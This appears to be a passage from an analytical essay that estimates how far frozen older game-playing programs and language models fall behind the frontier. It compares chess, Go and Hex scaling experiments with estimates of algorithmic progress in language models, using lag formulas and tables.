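Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, estimated that hardware had become 200 times faster since 1998. Crafty examined nearly 100,000 positions a second on a 300 MHz Pentium II and 20 million on a new four-core chip. Dirt, in *Hardware vs Software*, pointed out that a 450 MHz Pentium II had also come out in 1998. Hyatt eventually lowered his estimate to 132 times, after allowing for a faster 1998 machine and the efficiency lost by searching on four cores. Uri Blass estimated 75 times from the machines used for a Swedish rating list, and michiguel also considered 32 times, based on speed doubling every two years.

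The table combines these estimates with the 622-point gap. It uses michiguel's assumption of 75 Elo per doubling, so the software gap equals 8.3 doublings.

| Hardware growth in ten years | Hardware gain | Hardware's share | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 375 Elo | 38% | 6.2 years | 17 years |
| 75 times | 467 Elo | 43% | 5.7 years | 13 years |
| 200 times | 573 Elo | 48% | 5.2 years | 11 years |

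Even a sixfold difference between the hardware estimates changes the lag by only one year. The higher estimates count all four cores of the 2008 chip, but a program written for a single core could use only a quarter of that power.

The choice of Rybka also affects the result. Don Dailey, who had also run the MoGo scaling study, complained that supporters of software wanted a ten-year period that included an unusually strong program. According to michiguel, Fritz had improved by only about 375 points on equal hardware. With that figure and Blass's hardware estimate, hardware's share rises to 55%.

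The figure of 75 Elo per doubling is doubtful too, especially in fast games. Hyatt gave Crafty 100 times as much time as Glaurung, another program of the period, and Glaurung got one draw in 450 games. A hundredfold advantage is 6.6 doublings, or about 500 Elo at the assumed rate. If the programs were equal at equal time, Glaurung should have scored about 24 points. Either Crafty was already much stronger at equal time or each doubling was worth far more than 75 Elo.

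### An old program on a desktop against a new one on a phone

Hyatt thought an old program on new hardware might well beat Rybka 3 on old hardware. Don Dailey expected the same result, but he wasn't sure that an old program could make full use of a new machine.

Five years later, Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran a match of this kind with different programs. He had heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claim that all recent progress in chess programs came from faster computers. He put Komodo 8, then new, on a 2013 smartphone and Deep Shredder 10, a top program from 2006, on a four-core desktop. Komodo took about 50 times as long to search the starting position to the same depth on the phone as on the desktop.

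Komodo won four games on the phone and drew two, a score of 5–1 or a lead of 280 Elo. Since it was ahead despite the slower machine, Shredder would have needed more than 50 times as much computing power as Komodo to match it. This factor is larger than the one Hippke found for Stockfish over the same number of years.

The match lasted only six games because Silver had to enter the moves by hand, so the 280 points are very uncertain. He also measured the speed difference with Komodo alone. A reader asked whether a 2006 program could use a 2014 processor efficiently. If it couldn't, Shredder's real advantage was less than fiftyfold. The article appeared on the site of ChessBase, which was selling Komodo 8. Still, the result would be hard to explain if nearly all progress had come from hardware.

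### New software on old machines

Hippke's earlier experiments tested a new program at the speed of old computers, which corresponds to the first of Christiano's tests. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine and played it against slower copies of itself and several older programs. It still reached 2,850 Elo, Kasparov's level, at about the speed of a 100 MHz 486 computer from 1994. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

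In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke repeated the work but matched the results to years using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of general figures for processor speed. This moved the estimated date when Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994 to 1997. Programs of the time reached that level on home computers only around 2006, about nine years later.

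Even those nine years may be a slight overestimate, because Hippke kept the memory constant in the 2020 tests, although very old machines had much less. But a version of Stockfish rewritten for a 1997 processor would probably have run faster.

The 2020 experiments also included Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large neural network. It needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium. Newer software can lose much of its advantage on hardware it wasn't designed for.

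### How the gain from each doubling shrinks

Laskos's *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* is the best record of a single chess program's scaling. He matched Houdini 3 against itself, letting one side examine twice as many positions per move as the other. He played 5,000 games at each of the six smallest search sizes and between 1,000 and 2,000 at each of the larger ones. The table shows his results beside Hippke's for Stockfish 8, at roughly equal numbers of positions.

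| Positions per move | Houdini 3, Elo gained | Stockfish 8, Elo gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | – |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 16,000 against 8,000 | 237 | 201 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 1 million against 512,000 | 115 | 108 |
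| 2 million against 1 million | 93 | 35 |
| 4 million against 2 million | 79 | 28 |
| 8 million against 4 million | 78 | 20 |
| 16 million against 8 million | – | 14 |

Both programs gained hundreds of points per doubling in tiny searches and far less in large ones. Houdini's gains fell smoothly, while Stockfish's were uneven because Hippke played fewer games with it, as few as 100 in some matches. Stockfish 8 seems to level off earlier, though the two programs may count positions differently. All these figures come from self-play, so they are probably too high for other opponents.

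Laskos fitted a curve to the Houdini results and extended it. He predicted about 55 Elo per doubling when a program has 40 minutes for 40 moves, and about 45 when it has two hours. Adding up all future doublings gave a ceiling about 1,700 points above Houdini's rating in the 40-minute games. He also offered a simpler rule:

Elo gained by doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

Here N is the number of positions per move before the doubling. Another participant added up the gains from this rule and got a ceiling about 300 points lower. The two formulas agree well over the range Laskos tested but give quite different predictions for a very fast computer.

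Draws account for much of the flattening. In the smallest searches 16% of Houdini's games were draws, and in the largest 64% were. A draw pulls the score towards 50%, so the Elo difference shrinks even if the faster side still wins most of the decisive games. In the largest searches, the faster copy won 290 games and lost 70. Those games alone give a difference of about 247 Elo, compared with 78 when draws are included. For the smallest searches, the figures are 416 without draws and 303 with them. From the smallest searches to the largest, the gain therefore fell by 74% with draws included and by about 40% without them.

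Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, says that today's top chess programs gain almost nothing from a doubling of computing power, and wonders whether Go programs gain more. He gives no measurements. Draws would help explain such a difference, since Go has few or none. Projections for Go that use chess figures for Elo per doubling should allow for this.

### The answer depends on the strength to be reached

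As the returns from extra computing power shrink, a program needs more of it to close the same Elo gap. Suppose a new program is 300 Elo stronger than an old one at every search size, and the old program follows Houdini's curve. At 2,000 positions per move, the old program can close the gap with one doubling of computing power, but at 8 million it needs five doublings, or 32 times the computing power, according to Laskos's rule.

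Christiano found the same asymmetry when he used Hippke's graphs to compare the 1995 Fritz with Stockfish 8. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's computing power by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware progress mattered more for reaching 1995 strength. But the old program could not reach 2015 strength even with far more computing power, so software progress mattered more at that level.

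This makes it risky to use the new program's performance on an old machine to project how a frozen program will perform on newer hardware. Over about 20 years, software improved by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, and hardware by a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings. From these numbers, the formulas give a lag of about seven years and a catch-up time of about 11 years. But the old program may never catch up, because its gains from faster hardware become too small.

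With 32 times the computing power, Stockfish 3 could match its successor from eight years later, so it did not have this problem over that period. A measured multiplier like this one is reasonable for projections over five or ten years, but the old program's own curve is a safer guide over 20 years.

For Go, the discussion of Christiano's post includes only a commenter's report of KataGo's rank on a server. It doesn't include a match against an old program or a measure of how much computing power the old program would need. The Go estimates therefore still rely on scaling experiments. An experimenter could improve the estimates by running Pachi or another surviving MCTS program with 8, 64 and 512 times its original playouts and rating each version against newer programs of increasing strength.

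## When strength is fixed in training

Giving Pachi more playouts would show almost all the strength it could gain from a faster machine. The strength of AlphaGo and its successors also depends on training, so a forecaster has to decide what counts as "the same program" on future hardware.

A program with frozen weights can use faster hardware only to search more, as in the tests of AlphaGo and KataGo described earlier. If we freeze only the training method, someone can run it again on the new machine, with more games or a larger network, and get new weights. The new program can be stronger both because its network has learned more and because it can search more in each game.

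Training and search can partly replace each other. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo's author David Wu, posting as lightvector, compares learned knowledge to cached computation. A network that has learned to recognise a doomed group doesn't need to work out its fate again each time it plays. Across many games, he writes, Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of learning, the computing time per move, or the size of the model.

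### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) compares its rating with search, 5,185, with the ratings of the best humans. DeepMind rated the network at 3,055 when it played its highest-ranked move without search. The 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. DeepMind's ratings come largely from games between its own programs, so the gap is probably smaller against other opponents.

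The lower figure is close to the 3,140 that DeepMind had given the original AlphaGo on a cluster with 176 graphics chips. Better training had given the weights alone nearly as much strength as the older program got from its networks and a very large search combined.

These two ratings compare some search with none, so they don't show what another doubling would add. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports, in a review of search in games, that this family of programs gained strength faster than conventional ones as thinking time increased. A frozen network may therefore gain more from new hardware than an older program would, at least for a while.

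### Measuring both kinds of gain in Hex

The clearest measurements of training and search together come from Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Hex's rules are simple enough to run entirely on a graphics chip. The program MoHex plays perfectly on all these boards, which gives the ratings a fixed ceiling.

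The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other, with 1,024 games per pair. For each board he then plotted the best rating that any snapshot had reached with a given amount of training. The curve starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a nearly straight line and flattens again at perfect play, which he set at zero. On the rising part, his fit is:

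Elo = 510 × log10(training operations) − 430 × board width − 4,400

Ten times as much training computation therefore adds about 500 Elo, or 150 per doubling. Each extra line of board width lowers the rating by 430 points, which takes seven times as much training to recover. According to the equation, perfect play on the 9 by 9 board requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ training operations. The 500 is only approximate, because the slope was 600 per tenfold increase when Jones instead rated the snapshots by their games against a single strong opponent.

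Other games have very different slopes. Neumann and Gros, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the programs' playing strength, measured as odds of winning, grew with training computation to the power 0.55. That converts to 220 Elo for a tenfold increase, or 66 per doubling, less than half the Hex figure. The slope varies, but the straight-line relationship between strength and the logarithm of training is more general. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits such a line even to single-player tasks, by treating two agents' results on the same task as a contest.

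Jones also tested networks with frozen weights. He took snapshots from the 9 by 9 board and varied their search at play time from 1 position to 512, although training had always used 64. Each snapshot's rating rose along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a curve with a bend in it to part of his data for one of these networks, and reports that the curve predicted the rest accurately.

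A network with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength, and this ratio held until the search was down to a single position. If tenfold training adds 500 Elo, then fifteenfold search also adds 500, or about 128 Elo per doubling of search.

So while both curves are still rising, doubling search adds nearly as much strength as doubling training. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search deals only with the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise. Training is also done only once, while the extra search has to be repeated at every move.

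A frozen network's strength levels off at a point that depends on its training, but a new network with more training can go past that point. This is the important difference for a long projection. In Hex, the gains from training new networks stop only at perfect play.

### How much better the recipes became

If today's programs can be retrained on future hardware, the frontier can stay ahead only through a better training recipe. The compute multiplier measures that advantage as how many times more training computation the old recipe needs to reach the same strength.

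Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a study from OpenAI, estimate that AlphaZero needed eight times less than AlphaGo Zero, about a year after it. AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times fewer operations, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

The comparison counts AlphaZero's training only until it matched AlphaGo Zero, but it counts all of AlphaGo Zero's training. Neumann and Gros point out that AlphaGo Zero improved very little late in its training, so stopping it slightly earlier might have saved a lot of computation. Hernandez and Brown found this effect in image recognition, where their main estimate falls from 44 times to 30 if the old network's training stops at 99.6% of its final accuracy. The factor of eight could shrink in the same way.

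KataGo made a larger jump. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compared it with two open programs that had copied DeepMind's method: Facebook's ELF OpenGo and the volunteer project Leela Zero. KataGo overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 graphics chips, or 1.4 chip-years. ELF had used 2,000 chips of the same model for about two weeks, or 74 chip-years, 53 times as much.

Because a difference in chip time could come partly from engineering, Wu also counted the positions that each program's networks evaluated in self-play, weighted by network size. ELF's total was about 50 times KataGo's. This comparison leaves out the computation used to update the weights. The final KataGo and ELF networks were the same size, and in the rating games every program searched 1,600 visits per move under the same rules. KataGo also won 60 to 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against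 ELF, one with equal playouts and two with equal time.

The factor was about 10 against Leela Zero, which Wu considers conservative. Leela Zero's later networks were twice as large, so it used more computing per move at equal visits. It had also trained on some games from ELF's networks, and Wu did not count the computing used to produce them. However, bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of Leela Zero's training.

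Wu then looked for the source of the improvement by removing one technique at a time and training for about two days. For example, KataGo searches thoroughly on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, so it finishes more games with the same computation. Without this, training took 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board at the end. These predictions help it learn where it went wrong, not just that it lost. Without them, training took 1.65 times as long. The six factors multiply to about 9, so more than a fivefold difference from ELF remains. Wu attributes it partly to engineering and partly to techniques that become more valuable in longer training.

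The 50 is relative to ELF, a copy of AlphaZero that may have been more or less efficient than the original, so multiplying it by the 8 doesn't show that KataGo was 400 times as efficient as AlphaGo Zero.

All these factors also measure how much less computing the new recipe needs to reach the old recipe's strength. As in chess, the old recipe's computing might have to grow by a much larger factor to reach the new recipe's strength. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, an earlier DeepMind method that learned to play video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computing as AlphaGo to reach AlphaGo's level.

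### KataGo after 2019, and a rebuild in 2026

By 2022, KataGo's networks had used the equivalent of over 15,000 chip-days of training, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), about 29 times the 513 chip-days of Wu's original experiment. The project kept changing its networks and methods, so the later training was not just the original method run with more computing.

KataGo's training history shows what longer training can add without a larger network. It lists several networks that learned from the same stream of self-play games. Between about 136 and 145 days of self-play, the network with 20 blocks (groups of layers) went from 1,547 to 1,539 Elo, and the one with 40 blocks went from 1,680 to 1,690. The smaller network had apparently stopped improving. The larger one was about 150 points ahead by then, though each of its evaluations takes roughly twice as much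 computation. All the networks then gained a lot when the developers reduced the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights.

New training recipes keep appearing. In March 2026 the KataGo project released a network that an outside contributor had trained mostly on the project's existing public games, using a new optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). A larger network followed in April. The project publishes ratings for its networks but warns that the ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only each other.

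The AI researcher Eric Jang used that April network as the opponent for his own program, which he built from scratch with an AI coding assistant running many of the experiments. Jang reports in *AutoGo* that his best model wins 77% of games against the April network, a lead of about 210 Elo. He also says early experiments show gains from both more training and more search. But he doesn't give the total training computation or the search settings for the games, so we can't derive a compute multiplier from the result.

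KataGo's developers say that it wins more than 80 or 90% of games against various older programs, even when those programs get much more computing power. They don't specify how much more in their summary, but the result suggests that extra search often fails to make up for weaker training.

### The same program frozen in two ways

Suppose a program is at the frontier today and computing power doubles every two years, which gives four doublings in eight years. We can borrow the rates from an experiment on Hex, which measured gains of 150 Elo per doubling of training and 128 per doubling of search. Suppose also that better recipes cut the training needed for a given strength by a factor of eight over those eight years, which equals three more doublings of training. This is a cautious assumption, because DeepMind achieved about that much in one year.

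| | More training | More search | Better recipe | Total gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0 | 512 | 0 | 512 |
| Frozen recipe | 602 | 512 | 0 | 1,114 |
| Frontier | 602 | 512 | 452 | 1,566 |

The program ends up 1,054 points behind the frontier if its weights are frozen, but only 452 points behind if its recipe is frozen. If the frontier improved steadily, those gaps correspond to lags of 5.4 and 2.3 years. The catch-up times differ even more, at about 16 years for the weights and 3 years for the recipe.

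The 602-point difference between the two gaps is the Elo gained from sixteen times as much training. If recipes improved by a factor of 50 instead of eight, both gaps would grow by about 400 points and the difference would stay the same. At the Connect Four and Pentago rate of 66 Elo per doubling, the difference would be about 260 points.

The table probably overstates how well the frozen weights would do, because it assumes that their gains from search never shrink. If the network levelled off after two doublings, it would be 1,310 points and 6.7 years behind, and would never catch up. These numbers illustrate the method and aren't a forecast for Go, where nobody has measured both rates in a single experiment.

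Someone who will keep running a downloaded network on newer machines should project the weights. To estimate how much progress would continue if research stopped but hardware kept improving, one should project the recipe and include the compute needed to retrain.

### What can go wrong when an old recipe runs at a larger scale

The frozen recipe in the example uses its extra computing perfectly, but real recipes may not. Their developers choose settings that work on the machines they have, and those settings can be wrong for a much larger run. Jones's Hex recipe and Wu's Go recipe belong to the same family, but some of their settings differ greatly.

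| Setting | Jones, Hex | Wu, Go |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 0.5 million, enough for perfect play on 9 by 9 | about 20 million |
| Positions per training step | about 32,000 | 256 |
| Recent positions kept for training | 2 million | 250,000, rising to 22 million |
| Constant that controls exploration in the search | 1/16 | 1.1 |

Some of these differences come from the games and some from the scale. Jones could use such large training steps because his networks were tiny. He wasn't sure why such a low exploration constant worked best. Anyone who used his recipe unchanged on full-size Go might get a poor program and wrongly conclude that the method doesn't scale.

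It isn't always clear what it means to keep a setting the same. Wu used 256 positions per step because that was the most that fitted on one of his chips. On a newer chip with more memory, keeping the recipe unchanged could mean using 256 again or using as many as will fit. KataGo's training also followed a schedule: the network grew three times in the first eight days, the searches got larger after two days, and the learning rate fell near the end. The schedule has no rule for using sixteen times as much computing.

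Network size matters most here. Neumann and Gros found that the best size grew with training computation to the power 0.63, so with sixteen times as much computation, the best network is nearly six times as large. A recipe that kept the size fixed would miss the strength gained from a larger network. They calculate that, if their law applied to Go, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same computation by using networks up to a hundred times larger. They doubt that it applies exactly, because Go is much bigger than the games they studied. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position during play.

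Developers can design a training recipe to scale to larger networks. In *As Rocks May Think*, Jang (2026) describes asking his coding assistant to set up his Go network with maximal update parameterization, a method intended to let settings found on a small network carry over to a larger one. Such a recipe should fall less far behind on a bigger machine.

The KataGo network of March 2026 learned mostly from games that older networks had played, so its own training run was only part of the computing behind it. A frozen recipe that starts from those games has the same hidden advantage as a chess program with an opening book made on a large computer. It is fairer either to count the computing used to play those games or to make the recipe generate its own.

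Finally, an improvement that does almost nothing in a small training run can matter in a large one. In Wu's experiments, three of KataGo's techniques made little difference early in training but clearly helped later. One of them, which lets the network combine information from the whole board, was worth a factor of 1.6 after two days, and he suspected that its value was still rising. An old recipe without it would look almost as good in a short test, then fall further behind as training continued. Language models show the same pattern over a much wider range of scales. The constant factor of eight in the example could therefore be too small for the later years. Training both recipes at several compute budgets would improve the projection by showing whether the multiplier grows.

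## Applying the method to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using weights learned in training. As with KataGo, a forecaster can freeze either the weights or the recipe. The choice matters even more for language models, because most of them do nothing like a Go program's search unless someone has trained them or set them up to do it.

### Old weights on faster chips

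An MCTS program uses all the time it is given, so a faster machine gives it more playouts, but a language model stops when its answer is complete. A 2023 model on a 2026 chip assigns the same probabilities to each next token as it did on older hardware, apart from tiny rounding differences. Its answers arrive sooner and cost less, but they are no better. To improve them, the user has to use the saved computation in some other way.

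The simplest option is to ask for many answers and keep the best one. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, a fixed budget buys about four times as many attempts after three and a half years. A model that solved a problem 10% of the time would then solve it 34% of the time, but one that solved it once in a thousand attempts would succeed only 0.4% of the time. The formula also applies only if something can recognise a correct answer, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Without such a check, the user can take the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

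Even the fourfold increase may be too high. When a model generates text for one user at a time, its speed depends largely on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory, and memory speed at a fixed price has improved by only about 8% a year. Serving many users at once makes memory speed less of a limit.

A second option is to let the model reason at length before it answers. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computation by the same factor, much as in Go. But models use long reasoning well mainly because developers have trained them to, and that training changes the weights.

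The user can also put better software around the model, so that it can search documents, run code and retry after an error. This changes the program, even though the model's weights stay frozen. A projection should state whether it allows such changes.

### How far these additions lift an older model

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, can answer with or without extended reasoning. On an index of ten benchmarks, it scored 41 without reasoning and 50 with it, according to a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. On the same index, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, scored 21.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025. Reasoning therefore added nine points, about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.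 GPT-4 would probably gain less from reasoning, because Claude had been trained to use it.

Other estimates express such gains as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. An Epoch AI newsletter lists an increase of roughly 10 times for early reasoning models on science and mathematics questions, and 5 to 30 times for most individual techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Some of these techniques retrain the model, so the figures are a generous upper limit on what a model with frozen weights could gain.

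To compare these gains with the frontier's progress, we need a scale that covers both old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models had earned on 38 benchmarks. Their formula resembles the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common.

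Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with different units. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, a score of 167. The frontier therefore rose about 41 points in three and a half years, while the score of GPT-4's weights, used in the same way, did not change.

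Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated how capability rises with training compute when the recipe stays the same:

gain in capability = 0.168 × ln(increase in training compute)

A technique equivalent to 10 times the training compute therefore adds about 0.39 units of capability, which would raise GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.99. The frontier passed that level in September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared, so in September 2026 the improved GPT-4 would be about two years behind instead of three and a half. A technique equivalent to 30 times the compute gives almost the same lag, because those models raised the frontier in one jump.

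In the index's units, 0.39 is roughly 9 of the 41 points, since GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on one scale and about 24 points above it on the other. Even if GPT-4 could get the full benefit of early reasoning methods without retraining, which is unlikely, it would still be more than 30 points behind.

### How fast training recipes improve

For a frozen recipe, we need the yearly rate at which newer recipes reduce the training compute required to reach a given level. Published estimates range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 60 per year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still cites the full range.

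The lowest of these comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. Their formula relates a model's prediction error to its number of weights, N, and the amount of training text, D:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

The fitted formula is based on the assumption that better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D by a factor that grows exponentially with the date. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most later work rounds to 3.

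As in the regression for Go programs, compute and methods improved together, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed. The formula also treats all developers as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, whose author also worked on the study. After an update to the data, the interval ran from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

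Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by first measuring the effect of compute alone. They used three families of Llama models from Meta, with four models of different sizes in each, and assumed that all the models in a family shared a recipe. This gave the average of 0.168 in the formula above. After subtracting the effect of compute, they found that frontier models still gained 0.297 units a year:

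e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times less compute each year

The result depends heavily on twelve models. The first two families give 5 and 4 times a year, but the third gives 20. With statistical error, the range is 1 to 50.

The MIRI post takes a more direct approach. For each of several scores on its index, the author found the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but the reductions for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

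These figures measure how quickly models trained with less compute match a level that a model trained with more has already reached. This is usually faster than progress at the frontier, because a later model can learn from an earlier one's answers, and the count of its training compute doesn't include the earlier model's. Reasoning adds to the difference, because some of the apparent saving in training moves to answer time. After seven and a half months, Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the post's examples, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

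Estimates that agree can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of algorithmic progress, each a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. It argues that two concern training, while the third concerns the cost of running a model and mostly reflects small models that learned from larger ones.

Estimating the lag requires the rate of progress at the frontier, so 3 to 10 times a year seems more suitable than 60. Epoch AI's newsletter gives its author's best guess as 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but the author finds even 10 hard to reconcile with how little recipes seem to have changed. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are broadly similar.

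Progress that all developers share may be slower still. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency to shared improvements over a period in which frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. If compute grew fivefold a year, that period lasted a little over five years and the shared gain averaged only about 1.5-fold a year. Efficiency differed between developers by up to 61 times, so the projection depends heavily on whose training recipe we hold fixed.

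### The lag after three and a half years

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose somebody kept GPT-4's training recipe from March 2023 unchanged and ran it again in September 2026 with as much compute as the largest models of that time. At that rate, the new run would use about 280 times the original compute.

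The lag is T × s / (s + h), as before, with both rates in doublings a year. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings and threefold software progress is 1.58, so

L = 3.5 × 1.58 / (1.58 + 2.32) ≈ 1.4 years

The retrained model would be about as good as the frontier model of spring 2025.

Few people could pay for a training run that large. On a fixed budget, compute grows only as fast as computing per dollar improves, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts at about 1.3 times a year, or 0.38 doublings. The next table gives the lag for a growing budget and for two versions of the fixed budget. In the first version, we compare the old recipe with the best new recipe on the same budget. In the second, we compare it with the actual frontier, whose compute still grows fivefold a year.

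| Software progress per year | Old recipe gets the frontier's compute | Both on a fixed budget | Only the old recipe on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |

In the first column, the lag varies by about a year across estimates of software progress that differ twentyfold. In the last column, the rate of software progress hardly matters, because the old recipe has only 2.5 times its original compute and is almost as far behind as it could be. If chips improve by 49% a year instead, the top figure in the last column falls from 3.2 to 3.0 years.

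The catch-up times differ much more. With the frontier's compute, the old recipe would need another 2.4 years to reach the September 2026 frontier if software progress is threefold, and nearly nine years if it is sixtyfold. On a fixed budget, it would need more than 30 years even at the threefold rate.

Compute for the largest runs may also be growing more slowly than the long trend suggests. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute only doubled each year, the lag would be 2.1 years with threefold software progress and 2.5 years with sixfold.

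We can check the first column by looking up a date, as in the earlier examples. This requires no estimate of software progress. With 280 times the training compute, the formula for a fixed recipe adds 0.95 units to GPT-4's 1.60, giving 2.55. That lies between OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, at 2.51, and GPT-5 of August 2025, at 2.65, so the lag is between 1.1 and 1.4 years. The least favourable Llama family gives 2.28, the level of o1 of December 2024, and a lag of about 1.8 years.

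This is shorter than the 1.8 years in the table for sixfold progress, although both rely on the same study. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, so it reached the higher levels only recently. The table's figure is based on a steady rise. The check still depends on the assumption that GPT-4's recipe responds to compute as the Llama recipes do, and keeps doing so over a 280-fold increase.

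### When the advantage grows with scale

All these calculations use the same multiplier for small and large training runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to test that assumption. Gundlach and colleagues, who compared LSTMs with Transformers, found strong evidence against it.

They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same quality. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from the LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined saving was only a factor of 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test, such as better training data, brought the total for small models to a factor of about 76. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a gain of about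 22,000 times by 2023.

Much of the difference could come from the Transformer and from a rule that developers adopted in 2022 for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. The value of both grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the training budgets of 2023 and got a total gain of about 3,360 times. The switch from the LSTM to an early type of Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the new rule contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

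*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago study that reached a similar conclusion. Josephson's team reviewed several families of models and sorted improvements by whether they help at every scale or mainly in large training runs. The team then tested some of them on a reduced version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at every scale together saved a factor of about 3.5. For those that help mainly in large runs, including the Transformer, the team cites gains of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale.

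This study is weaker evidence because the team tested at only one small size and relied on published work for the large gains. The two studies also count savings differently. One of the three improvements, FlashAttention, makes training faster without reducing the number of arithmetic operations, so Gundlach and colleagues wouldn't count it as a saving in compute.

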